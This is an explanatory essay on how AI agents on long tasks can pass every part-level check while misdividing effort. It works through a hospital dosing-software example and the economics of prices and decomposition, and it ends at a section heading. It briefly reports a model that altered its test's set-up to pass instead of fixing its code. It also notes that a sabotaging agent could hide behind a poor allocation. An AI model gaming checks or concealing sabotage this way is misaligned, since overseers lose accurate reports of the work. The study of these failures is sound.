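# Value tradeoffs that only become visible at the level of the whole task

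## How every part can pass while the whole is misprioritized

People usually split a large task into parts and check each part when it is ready. This works well for finding a bad part, but much less well for finding a bad division of effort, where every part meets its standard and yet most of the time or money went where it did little. Operations researchers described the problem in the early 1950s, with business firms and government departments in mind. It has come up again with AI systems, because they now take on tasks so long that their supervisors tend to see the work in pieces.

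A small example with invented numbers shows how it happens. A hospital asks an AI agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor) to prepare software that calculates doses of medicines. The agent has 140 hours for three parts: polishing the interface, adding features and testing for safety. Extra hours improve every part, though each hour adds less than the one before. A part that gets x hours is worth w√x to the hospital, and the weight w is 1 for polish, 2 for features and 3 for safety testing. A part passes its check once it has had ten hours of competent work. Two of the possible divisions compare like this:

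| Division of the 140 hours | Polish (w = 1) | Features (w = 2) | Safety testing (w = 3) | Total value | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 40 / 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 28.5 | 44.3 | 3 of 3 |
| 90 / 40 / 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 3 of 3 |

The 90/40/10 division loses two sevenths of the value, and nobody did bad work: each part is as good as its hours allow. The trouble is that the three checks account for only 30 of the 140 hours and leave the other 110 free to go anywhere. Counting in whole hours, 6,216 different divisions use up the 140 hours and pass all three checks. Their totals run from 26.8, when polish takes every spare hour, up to 44.3. Somebody who knows only that three parts passed cannot tell where in that range the software lies. (Adding up the three values is itself a simplification, and a kind one for dosing software, where a handsome interface hardly makes up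 for a wrong dose.)

The *principal* here is the hospital, the body the work is for and whose values count. The *overseer* is the person or other AI system that checks the work on the hospital's behalf. *Task decomposition* is dividing the job into polish, features and testing, and people often divide these parts further until each is easy to do or to judge. The *allocation* is how the 140 hours are divided among the parts.

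Two ideas from economics explain why the 90/40/10 allocation is poor. The *marginal value* of an hour is what one more hour spent on a particular part would add. With ten hours already spent on safety testing, an eleventh would add about 0.46, while the ninetieth hour of polish added about 0.05. The *opportunity cost* of that ninetieth hour is the value of its best alternative use, the 0.46 in safety testing, so the hospital gave up nearly nine times what it got. Moving that hour to safety testing would raise the total by 0.41. Moving more hours until one more would add the same in every part leads to 10/40/90, and no division of 140 hours does better.

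### Longer tasks, more to divide

This problem would matter little if AI systems only did jobs of a few minutes, because a person could read the whole result and judge it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks how far they have moved beyond such short jobs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's "time horizon" as the length of task at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long the system runs. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models were reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's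 largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. If the same were true of the newer tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours, which is more than a working day even at the low end.

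METR counts work as one long task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new faults. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not qualify, because anyone could divide them among many workers. During a long task, the agent must repeatedly decide how much more effort to put into what it is doing and how much to put into something else. As time horizons lengthen, the agent makes more of these decisions, and the overseer does not see them.

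METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can score, and it found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people score the work as a whole instead. This could happen because agents meet the explicit criteria but divide their effort badly, or because they write untidy code or leave out the documentation, so the drop is at most suggestive evidence of misprioritization.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Task decomposition is an obvious tool, since a person who cannot judge 27 hours of work may well be able to judge half an hour of it. Under some proposals, approving all the parts even counts as approving the whole. Whether such a method can detect the difference between 44.3 and 31.6 depends on what the failure consists of.

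### Three conditions

A *part-level check* is a test of one part whose result does not depend on the other parts or on the total that they share. A task is misprioritized although every part is good when three things are true together:

1. Every part passes its part-level check.
2. No check of any kind refers to the shared total.
3. An *improving reallocation* exists: a different division of the same total that makes the whole better by the standards of the principal.

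If some part fails its check, ordinary inspection has found a fault and there is no puzzle. The hospital presumably enforces the limit of 140 hours, but this is consistent with the condition about the shared total, because a limit on the sum allows every possible division of it. The condition excludes any check whose result would change if hours moved from polish to testing while both stayed above ten. If an overseer did make such a check and accepted 90/40/10 anyway, that is an error of judgement by a person who had the facts.

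The most important condition in the definition is that reallocating the hours would improve the whole. This excludes cases where the whole disappoints only because 140 hours were too few. It also requires that hours can move between parts, which is often false for a human team (the interface designer may be useless at safety testing) and more often true for an AI agent that does all the parts itself. Finally, it makes the verdict depend on the principal's values. A hospital that cared three times as much about polish as about testing, with features in between, would be right to choose 90/40/10, and the same record of hours and passes would then describe the best possible job. An overseer who does not know what the principal cares about therefore cannot apply the definition, however complete the records are.

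The three conditions can all hold without the agent being at fault. The agent may have had no way of knowing that safety testing deserved a weight of 3, but the hospital still received software worth 31.6.

The parts of a task share more than hours. *Effort* includes attempts and computing power as well as working time. *Resources* are money, staff and equipment. *Risk* can also be divided, because a principal who will tolerate a certain overall chance of failure has in effect a fixed amount of it to allocate. The hospital can use up that amount by hurrying the import of patient records, which saves a day, or by hurrying the dose calculation, which saves an hour. *Emphasis* is the division of a reader's attention. Suppose the agent hands over its software with a twenty-page report in which eighteen pages describe the interface and one sentence near the end mentions that nobody tested the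 doses for infants. Each section may be accurate and clear, but the report as a whole is still a poor account of the software for the person deciding whether to switch it on.

### Failures that look similar

Long tasks go wrong in many ways, most of which are not misprioritization. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful range of cases. The team, at the AI data company Surge AI, further trained an existing language model on 363 office tasks and found that it also became better at repairing software, with its success rate on one demanding test rising from 20.5% to 26.3%. To explain the improvement, they studied how agents lose their way in nested work. Even an ordinary job can be deeply nested, and when they reconstructed one successful run on an office task, they found 53 goals on ten levels, with 29 subtasks at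 the bottom.

Their main example is a review of a company's software subscriptions that should end with advice on whether to renew, renegotiate or cancel each contract. They split the review into eight steps, from finding the contracts to writing the recommendation, and describe four ways it can fail.

In one of them, a locally sensible goal is globally wrong. The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes the contracts easy to compare but hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week, the deadline the review is about. This is misprioritization in the ordinary sense, but it does not meet the definition as it stands, because keeping the renewal date in the table would take nothing from any other step. The case would qualify if the agent had only one afternoon, spent it carefully converting forty contracts and never reached the notice periods. Each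 step it finished could then pass, even though a different use of the afternoon would have served the company better.

The case that does fit is one where a subtask succeeds but undermines a higher-level requirement. The agent cancels a cheap, barely used tool, which closes the budget gap but silently breaks a connection that another tool, which the company is keeping, depends on. The tools share a software budget. If the agent judged each tool separately by how much people used it, every decision passed its check, and the budget target only limited the total. A better allocation exists if the company could have saved the same amount elsewhere with a smaller loss, which seems likely for a cheap tool. The example is still mixed, because part of the damage comes from a technical dependence between two tools and would have occurred in a company with no budget problem.

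The two remaining failures fall outside this pattern because each gives a wrong or incomplete result that a better check of one part would reveal. In one, the agent sees that most of a tool's use comes from automated accounts, but it counts only logins by people when it compares the tools, so a tool in constant use appears idle. In the other, it lists spending from the finance department's workbook, and the list is consistent but omits subscriptions that employees paid for with their own cards.

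The lost logins are an instance of *compounding error*, in which a mistake at one step spoils the steps that build on it. Misprioritization needs no mistake at any step. It also differs from the failure of *parts that do not fit together*. Ritchie and colleagues describe a model that rewrote a component of a software repository and confirmed that the new functions were in place, but other code still called the old functions, which no longer existed. Testing the assembled program catches that kind of failure. It would not catch misprioritization in the hospital's software, which would run well after either division of the hours.

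Misprioritization also differs from a *wrongly chosen subgoal*, where the agent pursues something nobody wants. One model in the study had to work out how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. It divided clicks by visits instead of visits by clicks, got rates above 100%, noted that this was strange and continued. In the hospital case, the hospital wants all three subgoals, and the only question is how much of each. With a *gamed measure*, the part passes a check that it should fail. In one of the recorded runs, a model's own test exposed a fault in its code, and the model changed the test's set-up instead of the code. Ten hours of safety testing, by contrast, should pass their check.

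*Deliberate sabotage* requires intent, which the definition does not mention. An agent that wanted the dosing software to be unsafe could hardly choose a better allocation than 90/40/10, because its record of checks would be identical to that of an honest agent with poor judgement. A bad allocation therefore does not prove sabotage, and the loss is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

Because of how the cases in this study were selected, they cannot show how common misprioritization is among AI agents. Ritchie and colleagues compared runs on 103 tasks that the model failed before the extra training and passed after it, and chose their published examples for clarity. Each office task came with a program that tested the final result against several criteria, and a task passed only if it met them all. Badly divided work therefore passed if it met every criterion, and it could enter the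 sample of failures only if one of the criteria happened to depend on the division.

### Sub-optimization

The idea comes from operations research, which grew out of military planning and uses scientific method to choose among alternative means to an end. It nearly always studies one piece of an organisation at a time. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, the economist Charles Hitch (1953) warned his colleagues at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere that they were careless about the criterion they used to judge such a piece. He complained that they usually assumed the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. He wrote that calculating with the wrong criteria was "equivalent to answering the wrong questions", and he thought the field's quantitative methods might prove worse than useless to its new clients in government and industry.

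Another RAND economist, McKean (1953), elaborated the argument that same spring in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*. McKean defined sub-optimization as choosing among a relatively narrow list of operations, or ways of allocating resources, at any level below the highest in an administration. The word is now used as a criticism, but McKean used it for something nobody can avoid. The top management of a large firm cannot compare every possible use of every dollar, so it settles the broad division and leaves the rest to departments, which leave some of it to foremen. Similarly, a single person sets a rough budget for food, clothing and housing, then shops for shoes without reconsidering the rent. An AI agent working alone is in the same position as that shopper, so it also has to sub-optimize, even though it does the whole task itself.

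McKean worried that a department could become more efficient by its own measure while making the firm less profitable. A sales department may try to maximise sales per dollar of selling expense, and a foreman may try to minimise the number of rejected items per month. In government, where profit is not available as a check, an office may take pride in the number of letters each typist produces. McKean's most detailed example is a machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts to its customers. The delivery department counts its own costs but is likely to overlook that a fleet of trucks would give the firm more freedom in placing its factories, or that moving some goods by truck would leave other departments shipping less than full carloads. If the firm already owns trucks, their cost is their value in their best alternative use, which may be in a department the analyst never visited. The delivery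 department could also overlook benefits, such as advertising on the sides of the trucks.

McKean takes up Hitch's comparison of this problem to the difference between private and social cost. A factory that burns soft coal pays for the coal, but its neighbours pay the extra laundry bills and possibly the doctor's bills. Similarly, a part of a task that uses up hours leaves fewer for the other parts.

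Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* takes a later, blunter definition from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Improving a city's streetcars is a sub-optimization if the aim is to improve public transport as a whole, and solving all the partial problems will usually not solve the larger one. This goes further than the hospital example, where the parts only pass, because it holds even when each part is as good as anyone could make it with what it received.

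McKean's departments of 1953 push a measure as high as it will go, while the checks on the dosing software only require each part to reach a pass mark. That seems less harmful, but the checks give no guidance once a part has passed, so in the example the remaining 110 hours are allocated by habit or convenience. McKean remarks that some partial optimizations may give worse results than flipping coins. The 90/40/10 division is an example, since a division drawn at random from the 6,216 that pass would be worth more, about 39.3 on average.

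### Were the checks just badly written?

A sceptic will answer that the example proves little, because the hospital set the safety check at ten hours of work, which was far too low for software that calculates doses. If the hospital had required ninety, the bad division would have failed, so the sceptic's remedy is to write better checks.

Raising the safety check's minimum to 90 hours leaves only 30 hours free and increases the value of the worst division that still passes from 26.8 to 41.1. For anything dangerous, a high minimum protects against a foolish allocation while giving up little, and it works even if the overseer understands nothing else about the project.

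But the figure of ninety has to come from somewhere. In the example the best number of hours for safety testing is

140 × 3² / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 90.

Of the quantities on the left, only the 3, which appears twice, describes safety testing. The 140 is the shared total, and the 1 and the 2 belong to polish and features. If the hospital doubles the total to 280 hours, safety testing should get 180. If the hospital turns out to have little use for new features, and their weight falls from 2 to 1, safety testing should get about 115 hours. If features prove twice as valuable as expected, with a weight of 4, and polish keeps the ten hours that its check requires, safety testing should get about 47. Safety testing itself is the same activity in all of these cases. In the last case, keeping a ninety-hour requirement based on the old weights would limit the project's total value to 56.9, when 60.2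 was possible.

To write a check that sets the right number of hours for one part, someone has to know the total available and how useful the hours would be in the other parts. That person has already made the allocation, and the part-level check only applies that decision. The sceptic is right that a badly divided task implies that some check could have been better, but nobody could have found the better check by examining the part more closely.

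McKean, a sceptic, reached much the same conclusion. He thought the cure lay in better criteria, and advised lower levels to adopt the test that top executives would use if they had to look at the particular problem themselves. All his instructions for doing this require a department to look beyond itself, at what its resources would be worth elsewhere and what others gain or lose from its choices. He also thought that charging for things could convey some of this information without having to instruct every unit. The Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that used to get them free on request, so that the units would recognise that these had other uses. The general form of this device in economics is a common price for every part. McKean saw limits to it. Soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance will probably look after them as the Defense Department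 would wish, but if they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might make choices the department would not want. The prices and the purchasing power have to be right, and setting them also requires someone who can see across the parts.

Timing further weakens the sceptic's position. An overseer normally writes the checks before the work begins, when the weights are guesses. McKean notes that a decision higher up, such as moving the factory, can reverse an analyst's answer. In the sort of task that METR has in mind, where every repair uncovers further faults, the work itself also produces surprises, and the agent sees them first. By the fortieth hour it may have learned that the dose calculation is full of errors and that the interface was fine after twelve hours. The best division of time has then changed, but the ten-hour checks will pass whether or not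 the agent acts on what it found.

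## When good parts add up: separability and a common price

McKean's advice to charge departments for what they use rests on a short mathematical argument. It gives the conditions under which people who each look after one part, and know little about the others, will together find the best way to divide a shared total. These conditions are stricter than the hospital example suggests.

Suppose a task has n parts and a total T of some resource to divide among them. Part 1 is worth v₁(x₁) to the principal if it receives the amount x₁, and so on. The problem is to choose the amounts so as to

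maximise v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ T.

Writing the value of the whole as a sum assumes the task is *separable*, meaning the value of one part does not depend on what happens in the others. It also assumes that one scale can measure every part, which is a strong assumption when several values are at stake. The example of the hospital's dosing software is designed to satisfy both assumptions. T is 140 hours, and the parts are worth √x₁ (polish), 2√x₂ (features) and 3√x₃ (safety testing).

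### Equal marginal values

If an extra hour is worth more in one part of a task than in another, moving a little time from the second part to the first raises the total value. In the best division of time, the marginal value of an hour must therefore be equal in all the parts.

After x hours, a part with weight w has a marginal value of w/(2√x), which is the slope of w√x. At 90/40/10 this comes to 0.053 for polish, 0.158 for features and 0.474 for safety testing. At 10/40/90 it is 0.158 in all three. (The eleventh hour of testing adds 0.46 as a whole, a little less than 0.474, because the slope falls during the hour.)

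The rule concerns the last hour spent on each part and does not directly depend on how much the part matters. Testing matters most to the hospital, but giving up the tenth hour of polish for a ninety-first hour of testing would lose slightly more (0.162) than it gained (0.158).

A part that has no time to give up is an exception. If features have a weight of 4 and polish must keep its ten hours, then under the best division an hour is worth 0.219 in features or testing but only 0.158 in polish. The hospital would gain by moving time out of polish, but the minimum prevents it.

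Equal marginal values also don't guarantee a good division unless returns diminish. Suppose there are ten hours to divide between two parts, and x hours spent on either part produce a value of x², so each hour adds more than the one before. At five hours each, the marginal values are equal, but the total is 50, the lowest possible. Spending all ten hours on either part yields 100. Returns increase in roughly this way for work that is valuable mainly once it is finished, such as moving a hospital's records to a new database.

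### A price in place of instructions

To apply the rule directly, someone has to know the marginal value of an hour in every part. A common price achieves the same result with less knowledge. The centre (whoever controls the shared total) announces a charge of p per hour. Whoever is responsible for a part then chooses the number of hours x that maximises v(x) − px, which means continuing until another hour is worth no more than p. Everyone faces the same p, so the marginal values end up equal without anyone comparing them.

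In the hospital's case the best request at price p is (w/2p)² hours. The centre adds up the requests and changes the price until they fit. Leaving aside the ten-hour minimums, a search might go like this:

| Price per hour | Polish | Features | Safety testing | Total hours | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 56.3 | 87.5 | 35.0 |
| 0.100 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 225.0 | 350.0 | 70.0 |
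| 0.133 | 14.1 | 56.3 | 126.6 | 196.9 | 52.5 |
| 0.160 | 9.8 | 39.1 | 87.9 | 136.7 | 43.8 |
| 0.158 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 140.0 | 44.3 |

The simplest version of the search raises the price when requests exceed the supply and lowers it when they fall below it. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, credit this procedure to the economist Barone. Lange and Lerner later developed it in the debate on "market socialism", as a way for a planned economy to imitate a competitive market.

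The best number of hours for safety testing depends on only two things outside testing itself, the total and the weights of the other two parts, and the price combines them into one number. If the hospital doubles the total, the price that fits falls to 0.112, and the person in charge of testing asks for 180 hours without having to know what changed.

### Everett's theorem

The argument so far has used slopes and diminishing returns. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that one important half of it needs neither. Let f(x) be the value of a plan x, and let g₁(x), …, gₘ(x) be the amounts that it uses of m shared resources. Choose a price u₁, …, uₘ for each resource, none of them negative, and find a plan x* that maximises the value net of charges,

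f(x) − u₁g₁(x) − … − uₘgₘ(x).

Then x* is the most valuable of all the plans that use no more of any resource than x* does.

The proof takes three lines. Let x be any plan that uses no more of any resource than x*. Because x* has the highest value net of charges,

f(x*) − Σ uᵢgᵢ(x*) ≥ f(x) − Σ uᵢgᵢ(x), and therefore f(x*) ≥ f(x) + Σ uᵢ[gᵢ(x*) − gᵢ(x)].

No price is negative and neither is any of the brackets, so f(x*) ≥ f(x).

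None of this requires the value to be smooth, the plans to be divisible, or even the task to be separable. But if the task is separable, so that both the value and the resource use are sums over the parts, the maximisation splits into one small problem for each part, and different people can solve these problems without consulting one another. Everett therefore recommended the method for dividing limited resources among independent activities.

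The theorem does not guarantee that the plan will fit the budget. Each row of the table is the best division of its own total, so a price of 0.133 gives the best use of 197 hours, but the hospital has only 140. Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true one. However, it may not find one for the total the centre has.

He also left largely open how to choose the next price. Two RAND researchers, Brooks and Geoffrion, proposed a method in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (1966). It treats the plans found so far as if the centre could blend them, and sets the next price to what an extra unit of the resource would be worth in the best blend. With a single resource this is easy to do by hand. The first two prices in the table are guesses. They led to plans worth 35 using 87.5 hours and 70 using 350 hours, so each extra hour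 between them adds 35/262.5, or 0.133, which is the third price. The same calculation on the first and third rows gives the fourth price, 0.160, which already produces a plan within four hours of the limit and about 1% below the best value.

### Planning by exchange of messages

Each part of a real firm or ministry also has its own internal limits, such as its machines and staff, and a central planner would rather not have to learn them all. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, gave a procedure for this situation when the problem is linear, meaning that values and resource use rise in proportion to activity.

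1. The coordinator announces a price for each shared resource.
2. The manager of each part finds the best plan for that part at those prices, within its own limits, and submits it as a proposal.
3. The coordinator works out the best mix of all the proposals received so far, old ones included, that stays within the shared limits. The same calculation yields new prices.
4. The managers reply to the new prices with new proposals, and this continues until no manager has a proposal that would improve the mix.

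The process ends after a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe thought it also gave some rationale for decentralised decisions in firms.

Kornai and Liptak (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, reversed the messages for national planning. The centre hands out quantities, and the sectors answer with shadow prices, which are what one more unit of each resource would be worth to them. For the hospital at 90/40/10, the answers would be 0.053, 0.158 and 0.474, and the centre would see which way to move the hours. Kornai and Liptak modelled the exchange as a game between the centre and the sectors, and proved that under certain regularity conditions the value of the game equals the best result a planner could get by solving the whole problem centrally.

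In linear problems, a price alone may not determine how to divide a resource. Suppose two parts are each worth 1 per hour for up to 100 hours, and there are 140 hours. At any price below 1, both managers ask for 100 hours, and at any price above 1, they ask for none. At a price of exactly 1, they have no reason to prefer one amount to another, so somebody must decide who gets what. *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* (1975) points out that such models usually cannot be run by prices alone, and that the Dantzig-Wolfe procedure also has to hand down the weights of the final mix. The difficulty does not arise in the hospital example because, with its square roots, each price leads to exactly one best request.

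### Budgets within budgets

The parts of a large task usually have parts of their own. Safety testing might consist of testing the dose calculations and the imported patient records, and an agent may give all the testing to a second agent with a fixed number of hours. Economists studied this arrangement in household budgeting. In *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, Strotz (1957) described a person who first divides income among branches such as food and clothing, and then spends each allotment "with no further references to purchases in other branches" (quoted in Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975, *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*).

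As Blackorby, Primont and Russell explain, early work on the subject treated several separate questions as one. One of these is whether the second step is safe, which it is if the trade-off between any two items in a group does not depend on the amounts outside the group. Economists call this *weak separability*. It allows clothing to affect how much food as a whole matters, as long as it does not affect the choice between bread and rice. The hospital example assumes the stronger condition that the values of the groups add up. Even weak separability would fail if the features team added dosing for infants, because that would change the best way to divide the testing hours. A tester who had a fixed budget and knew nothing about the other parts would then go on testing the wrong things.

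The other question is how much the person who first divides the budget among groups has to know. Someone who knew every price and preference could solve the whole problem at once, so the interesting case is someone who has only one summary figure for each group. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when such figures are enough. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970) then built a budgeting procedure that uses them and showed that it is consistent exactly when preferences are separable into *homothetic* parts. A group is homothetic if the best proportions within it stay the same whatever the size of its budget.

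The hospital's testing can serve as an illustration. Suppose dose calculations have a weight of 2.4 within it and imported records a weight of 1.8. The best split is then 64% to 36% at any budget, and the value of x hours of well-divided testing is

2.4√(0.64x) + 1.8√(0.36x) = 3√x.

The hospital therefore needs only the number 3 to account for testing when it divides the 140 hours. If the records needed twenty hours of preparation before anybody could test them, the hospital would spend a small testing budget entirely on dose calculations but would spend part of a large one on the records. No single weight could then describe testing, and the hospital would have to work out what testing could achieve at each possible budget.

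In *Two-Stage Budgeting through Utility Maximization and Expenditure Minimization under Homogeneous Separability*, Atoo and Codognato (2025) prove that the summary figure is the least money a household can spend to get one unit of the group's value. Their proof assumes that the household spends something on every item, a condition they say earlier treatments neglected.

### Items that cannot be split

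Hours come in small units, but much of what a task has to choose among does not. An agent either runs a full security audit or leaves it out. Suppose a budget of 10 has to cover some of three items, each of which somebody must take whole or leave:

| Item | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 45 | 9 |

The best affordable choice is B and C, which together cost exactly 10 and are worth 90, but no price selects just those two. At any price below 10, A is worth more than its charge, so whoever is responsible for A takes it. At a price of 10 or more, B and C are worth less than their charges, so nobody takes either. Between 9 and 10 the price selects A alone, for a value of 60, and below 9 it selects all three, at a cost of 16. At exactly 9, A is still selected and B and C are worth exactly their charges, but adding either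 one exceeds the budget. The price system loses a third of the available value even though everybody has calculated correctly.

Everett's theorem still holds here. Item A alone is the best use of 6, and all three items together are the best use of 16. But the best use of 10 falls below the straight line between them, which is at 96 for a cost of 10. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* (1968) gives the general condition for yes-or-no choices, which is that the method can find a best plan only if that plan is a corner of the corresponding problem with divisible items. Brooks and Geoffrion concede that the known guarantees of suitable prices do not cover such choices, the kind that interested Everett most.

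They also suggest an interpretation in which the 96 is attainable. If the same choice came up many times and the budget had to balance only on average, the centre could take A alone six times out of ten and all three items the other four times. The average cost would be 10 and the average value 96. This might work for a monthly purchasing decision, but it doesn't help with a single piece of software.

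How much this matters depends on the size of the items. If you take items in order of value per unit of size until the next one does not fit, the loss is smaller than the value of that next item. This loss is too small to notice with a thousand small items, but it can be a third of the total with three large ones.

Prices can work for large items if the centre can set a separate one for every combination of items and every person who receives it. But thirty different items form more than a billion combinations, so the centre would need more than a billion prices for each person. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proved that, in the worst case, finding the best allocation takes at least as much communication as a complete description of one participant's preferences. Identical items are much easier, because the number of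 bits needed to get as close as one likes to the best allocation grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. An hour of an agent's time is much like any other hour, so dividing hours is closer to this easier case than choosing among thirty different audits is.

### Parts that depend on one another

Prices can also fail because the parts are not separable. Suppose the agent can spend ten hours building a feature for infant dosing and another ten testing the doses. The hospital will not switch on the feature untested, and the tests are useless without the feature, so either alone is worth nothing, while the two together are worth 30.

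At a price of 1 per hour, the feature and the tests together cost 20 and are worth 30, so the agent should do both. But if neither exists yet, whoever considers the feature alone sees a charge of 10 and no benefit, and whoever considers the tests alone sees the same, so both decline. Lowering the price does not help unless it falls to zero.

Now suppose the price rises to 2 because hours have become more valuable elsewhere. The pair costs 40 and is worth 30, so the agent should drop it. But if both parts are already in the plan and the agent judges them separately, it will keep both, because dropping either the feature or the tests alone would save 20 and lose the full 30. Judging the parts separately, which wrongly left the pair out at the lower price, now wrongly keeps it in.

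Treating the feature and its tests as a single twenty-hour part removes the problem at both prices. The choice of where to divide a task should therefore take account of value as well as convenience, since a division that makes each piece easy to check may separate a pair like this one. Regrouping cannot resolve every dependence, because in a closely connected task the only safe group may be the whole. Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, concluded that the decomposition procedure can still provide internal prices when a firm's divisions affect one another's costs, but that in many cases no prices would lead the divisions to independently make the decisions that are best for the company.

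### A third level

Many planning schemes of the 1970s passed down goals instead of prices. A central unit gave each manager a numerical goal, the manager combined proposals from operating units to come as close to it as possible, and the central unit revised the goals using the report it got back. Davis and Whitford (1985), in *A Note on the Optimality of the Modified Generalized Goal Decomposition Model*, showed that extending such schemes from two levels to three or more is generally not straightforward, although several papers had suggested it was.

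A year later, in *On the Nonoptimality of Three-Level Goal Programming Composition Models*, Davis and Whitford (1986) gave a simple example with two managers, each with one operating unit that has to produce between 50 and 100. The centre must set two goals that add up to 100, and each unit of output above or below a goal incurs a penalty of 10. If both goals are 50, both managers can meet them exactly. One published scheme can never reach this solution because its central unit can only assign the whole 100 to one manager and nothing to the other. A second scheme can get stuck at goals of 100 and 0. The second manager's operating unit then produces its minimum of 50 against a goal of 0, for a penalty of 500.

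The third level adds a timing problem. Suppose the second manager has a goal of zero and has so far received only one proposal from the operating unit, to produce 100. If the manager reports to the centre immediately, the report implies that a goal of 50 would carry a penalty of at least 500. If the manager first goes back to the unit and learns that it could produce 50, the same calculation gives the correct penalty of zero. The two lower levels therefore have to finish their exchange before the manager reports to the centre, and the centre cannot tell from the report whether they have.

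Davis and Whitford found that a two-level scheme can also go wrong on this example. They blamed ties, because at several points more than one answer is equally good and success depends on which one the code picks. Replacing the flat penalty of 10 per unit with one that grows with the square of the miss can remove the fault, but it requires much more computation. Prices have the same difficulty with ties in linear problems. They also did badly in earlier tests, which Davis and Whitford (1981) report in *The Generalized Hierarchical Model*. A three-level scheme whose centre received only shadow prices failed to reach a stable solution to any of the test problems without substantial modification, while one that reported the size of the misses came close to the best solution.

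### Do parts with one goal still need prices?

Textbooks tend to present prices as a way to get people with different interests to take account of one another. One system, or copies of it, may handle all the parts of an agent's task with a single goal, so perhaps they could do without prices.

John Wentworth and Wei Dai, who both write about AI alignment, disagreed about this while discussing a proposal in which an AI system answers a hard question by passing pieces of it to many copies of itself. Wentworth expected this arrangement to have the usual problems of bureaucracies. Dai replied that the economic theories that explain those problems all assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, he argued, most of the inefficiencies would vanish, and it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist.

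Wentworth had read the same literature but concluded that the hard part is working out how much each contribution is worth. Prices supply that information, which people would otherwise lack even if they agreed about everything. Wentworth drew partly on personal experience of start-ups of about twenty people, which had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everybody seemed to want the same thing.

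A third participant supported this with the case of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours each week negotiating rules, such as allowing takeaway food after twenty minutes in the oven, or a walk with a friend at a distance of six feet. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. To set the charge, they worked out what such a chance would cost each housemate, given the value that person placed on staying alive, and added up the results. After that, everybody did as they liked, estimated the risk and paid the house. They spent less time negotiating and nobody had to enforce anything, although the housemates had already trusted one another to be honest.

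The old rules were part-level checks, applied to each activity separately and never to the total risk. The charge was a common price for risk. Unlike the hospital, the housemates had no fixed total to divide, so they could leave the price alone and accept whatever amount of risk resulted. Everett's theorem implies that this risk would be well divided, provided that the housemates estimated their risks correctly and a dollar meant about the same to each of them. A rich housemate among poor ones would have bought more than a sensible share. The story is one satisfied member's account, and it is better evidence that a price can be convenient among friends than that they needed one.

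Dai agreed that naming a price can reveal hidden costs, but added that people with different interests have a reason to misstate the price, so some worthwhile trades fail. On this view, shared goals remove the reason to misstate the price, but the costs still have to be worked out. Dai doubted that this mattered much in the proposal under discussion, which in theory has an unlimited supply of free labour to do that work.

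Wentworth also remarked that economists' mathematics usually introduces prices through conflicting goals. There are exceptions, and they support Wentworth's view. Groves and Radner studied a *team*, a group with one common objective, and asked readers to picture each manager as a computer to be programmed. A resource manager knows how much of a resource there is, and each enterprise manager knows the local conditions of production. In their model, exchanging a price for a set of demands once does exactly as well as having every enterprise manager send the resource manager a full report. As the number of enterprises grows, the percentage loss relative to everyone having all the information approaches zero. The result depends on a particular (quadratic) form of production, with approximate versions for other forms. The price should not be taken too literally, because after a single exchange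 the managers' best decisions do not maximise profit at any price common to all of them.

Nisan and Segal's theorem is more general. Any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if all the participants are truthful, so the need for prices does not come from conflicting interests. The theorem does not quite settle the argument with Dai, because an unlimited supply of labour could in principle exchange a billion messages about thirty items. But it does apply to every real system, because sending messages uses resources.

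The theorem also covers the easier job of checking a proposed allocation. Nisan and Segal show that this amounts to announcing supporting prices along with the allocation. For 10/40/90 the price would be 0.158 an hour, and whoever is responsible for each part could confirm that its hours are right at that price without knowing anything about the other parts. No price would work for 90/40/10, because ninety hours of polish are right only at 0.053 an hour, and at that price ten hours of safety testing are far too few.

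## Several values at once: the exchange rates that choices imply

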